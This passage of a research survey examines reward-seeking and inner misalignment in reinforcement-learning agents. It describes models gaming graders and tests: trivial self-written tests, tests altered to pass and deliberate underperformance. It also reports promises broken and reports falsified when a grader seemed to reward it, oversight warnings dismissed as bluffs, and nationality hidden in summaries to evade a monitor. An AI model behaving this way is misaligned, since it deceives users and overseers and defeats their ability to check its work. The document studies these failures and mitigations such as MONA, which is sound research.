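More than one of these could be true. No published study appears to have made this comparison, which would be expensive. If one learned update rule trains a hundred agents, we can learn a lot about that rule from their choices, but together they count as only one observation of what outer loops tend to produce.

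### Acting without reward

In *What is inner alignment?*, Jan Leike, who helped to design the prisoner's dilemma test described earlier, discusses a setting he calls "rewardless meta-RL". Training works as in RL², except that the agent never observes its reward. At the end of the lifetime, a reward function that exists only in training calculates the total reward, which the outer update uses.

To do well on a new task, the agent has to recognise from its observations what would earn reward. Its network therefore comes to contain an implicit reward function, which may be hard to find by inspection. Leike calls an agent inner misaligned if this function differs from the desired one on the tasks it faces after training.

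His simplest case is a bandit that returns a list of numbers instead of a reward. Suppose it returns two numbers, the first of which is the true reward. In training the two are always equal, so a network that averages them makes no errors. After training, one arm returns 1 and 0, and another returns 0.4 and 1. The averages are 0.5 and 0.7, so the agent settles on the second arm and gets 0.6 less true reward per pull than it would from the first. It still explores and compares the arms competently, but it maximises the average instead of the true reward.

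Leike's best example from a real experiment is a 2021 maze test by Koch, Langosco and colleagues. Their agent learned to reach a gem that was always yellow. When it later had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem, it consistently went to the star.

An agent that keeps working after reward disappears may therefore be pursuing something that used to come with reward, rather than reward or the intended task. Leike applies the same reasoning to language models. A model trained to play many board games from written rules has to work out the aim of each new game. It might misread rules written in an unfamiliar style and then plan well for the wrong aim. He proposes retraining the agent on the new tasks with a reward function that designers still trust on them. This requires designers to notice that the tasks have changed and to prevent dangerous mistakes until retraining is complete.

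### A toy model of how reward-seeking spreads

*Physics of RL*, an essay from 2026, asks when ordinary reinforcement learning would make a model reason about reward. It sorts each of the model's attempts at a task into those that involve such reasoning and those that do not. If p is the share of reward-seeking attempts, S their average reward and L the average reward of the others, the expected reward is

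J = p · S + (1 − p) · L.

The essay calls S the reward-seeking skill and L the local skill. Each of p, S and L is a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), of its own underlying variable. With z, u and v for the variables behind p, S and L, following the gradient of J gives

dz/dt = p(1 − p)(S − L)

du/dt = a · p · S(1 − S)

dv/dt = b · (1 − p) · L(1 − L).

Reward-seeking becomes more common as long as it earns more than the alternative. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it, at a rate set by that skill's "learnability" (a or b). Either skill can eventually reach a perfect score, so a model can master the task without thinking about reward.

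On a single task, reward-seeking can win by starting with a higher average reward, provided the local skill does not catch up too fast, or by starting with no advantage but improving much faster.

The number of tasks matters because learning on one task can carry over to others. Suppose p is 1%, S stays at 0.7, L is 0.3 and b is 1. With a single task, the local skill catches up when p has risen only to about 1.01%, and reward-seeking then declines. Now suppose there are N such tasks, and a tendency to reason about reward carries over fully between them while local skills do not carry over at all. Then z rises N times as fast, but each local skill improves no faster than before. Reward-seeking reaches half of all attempts before the local skills catch up if N is at least about 70, or at least about 700 if p starts at 0.1%.

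*Physics of RL* reports a similar pattern, in which the number of tasks needed rises as the initial p falls, nearly linearly on a log-log plot. The pattern also appeared in simulations with up to 10,000 different tasks, where more similar tasks shared more of what the model learned.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that reward-seeking carries over at least as well as local skills. A commenter on the essay notes that arithmetic also carries over well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. A general habit of following instructions might carry over well too, but the model includes only reward-seeking and local skills. Another objection is that reward-seeking may be useless without local skills, in which case training might simply improve those skills. The essay warns against taking the details seriously and proposes testing the model on small language models whose skills and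 starting habits experimenters can set. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* makes the related point that the solution a model learns can depend on which strategies it happens to try early on.

The model has no outer loop, but it matters for the matched comparison above. Meta-training usually involves many varied tasks, which could encourage reward-seeking even if the outer optimiser had no effect of its own. Agents trained without an outer loop would therefore need the same variety of tasks.

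### Experiments on language models

The most direct recent tests of reward-seeking use language models. The models' developers have not reported training them with meta-gradients, so the results are only indirect evidence about outer optimisers. But language models make one part of the test easier, because experimenters can describe the task and the reward separately.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a test close to the switch test. The model receives an instruction about which number to output and a hint that a different output would earn reward. The experimenters gave this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. The late version followed the hint more often than the early version or the finished o3. As training went on, the model also followed hints labelled "score" or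 "grade" more often, but it did not follow those labelled "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just obeying any hint.

The late version sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt called this misaligned or warned that a human would review its reasoning. In some cases it reasoned that the warning was a bluff. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI also reported that reasoning about grading and oversight increased during this kind of training, across safety tests, capability tests and games. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes: a tirade* disputes how much the published transcripts show.

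A prompt that mentions reward may look like a test, and the model may respond to that. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believe by training them on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy of a model learned that graders prefer one style of code and users prefer the opposite. Another copy learned the reverse. The documents described preferences but never showed a model acting on them. With R for how often a copy uses style f, the measure is

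R(grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer f).

A positive difference means the model favours the grader's preference over the user's. The opposing preference is necessary because a model that learns only what graders like may infer that users like the same thing. Early trials left out the opposing preference, and the method failed to identify what models had been trained to pursue.

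Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They had trained one version to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right target, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards graders in three of four sets of coding tasks.

They then tested four saved versions of o3 on 14 sets of coding tasks. During training, the models increasingly sided with graders against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve graders.

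The method also worked for a moral choice. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise, in about 300 attempts per condition.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
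| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

So the late version behaved most honestly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks that it could pass by altering the tests. On one choice of coding style, the model's average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

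Højmark and colleagues list several limits. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Models often failed to recall the invented facts while working, so a small difference might reflect poor documents rather than an absence of reward-seeking. The extra training can also have side effects. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes an attempt to teach Kimi K2.5 that it would lose abilities if it scored too well on a test. The model sometimes believed it had already lost them and deliberately did badly.

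These methods also can't show whether a model pursues reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests changing what a model believes about the grader's power over the model's long-term goals. A model that seeks approval for its own sake should behave the same whether or not it believes the grader has that power.

Redwood Research proposes another approach, called the honest test. Developers truthfully offer a model control of its own training inside an isolated system. A model that cares only about reward on the present episode should set its reward to the maximum. However, it might not believe the offer, and a model that wants influence in deployment would have a reason to refuse. Training models to pass such tests could teach them to distrust the offer.

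The o3 results suggest that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it believes graders reward. No one has reported that o3's training used an outer loop that differentiates through the model's updates, so if a meta-trained model turned out to seek reward, this alone would not show that the outer optimiser was responsible.

### Reducing the pressure

A shorter outer horizon gives less credit to traits that only increase reward later, but it introduces short-horizon bias. Context swapping can also limit credit for effects on later data, but it failed when copies of the environment diverged.

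Designers can also use fewer meta-parameters or choose ones that cannot store a goal, such as a learning rate. The outer optimiser can then discover less.

A third approach limits how many steps ahead an agent's own training looks, while a person or another model supplies the foresight. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Instead of the full return, a MONA agent learns to maximise only

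rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward for action a in state s, and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the action's consequences. In Catch, a small reward for each move towards the pellet could serve as approval. A move that secretly set up a later reward would earn nothing extra unless the overseer judged it useful.

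Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments. Within each experiment, both methods received the same rewards at each step. Two of the experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and had two steps per episode.

In the first experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. It received reward for valid tests and then for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made it easy to write a program that passed. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the programs were better. Each method had ten training runs.

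In the loan experiment, the model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not catch this. When the experimenters changed only the nationality, this model's accuracy fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not. The MONA model's decisions were about as good as possible without knowing the applicant's nationality.

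The last experiment used a small grid world in which the agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box falling in, so an agent could block the camera with one box and then earn the reward for both. Blocking the camera earns nothing immediately, and the MONA agent did not learn to do it, but agents trained to look more steps ahead did.

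In this experiment, the agent could solve the task while looking only one step ahead if approval was accurate. With noisier approval it needed a longer horizon, which also made the agent more likely to block the camera. Even with very noisy approval, some intermediate horizons led to the intended behaviour.

Approval has to come from judgement rather than results. In a variant of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made the decision, and the outcome determined how much approval the summary received. The model then again learned to hide nationality in its summaries.

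MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming experiment, for example, the model could still write a program that contained the expected answers. MONA also prevents an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer cannot recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which at first looked like a mistake to expert players. Because of this drawback, they do not recommend MONA for present-day systems, whose faults developers can still mostly detect and correct.

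The MONA experiments did not include an outer loop, and adding one could weaken MONA's protection. If an outer optimiser adjusted how many steps ahead the agent looked and was judged by total reward, it would favour a longer horizon in the grid world, because blocking the camera earns more reward. Designers who use MONA inside an outer loop would therefore have to fix the horizon or judge the outer loop by something other than total reward.
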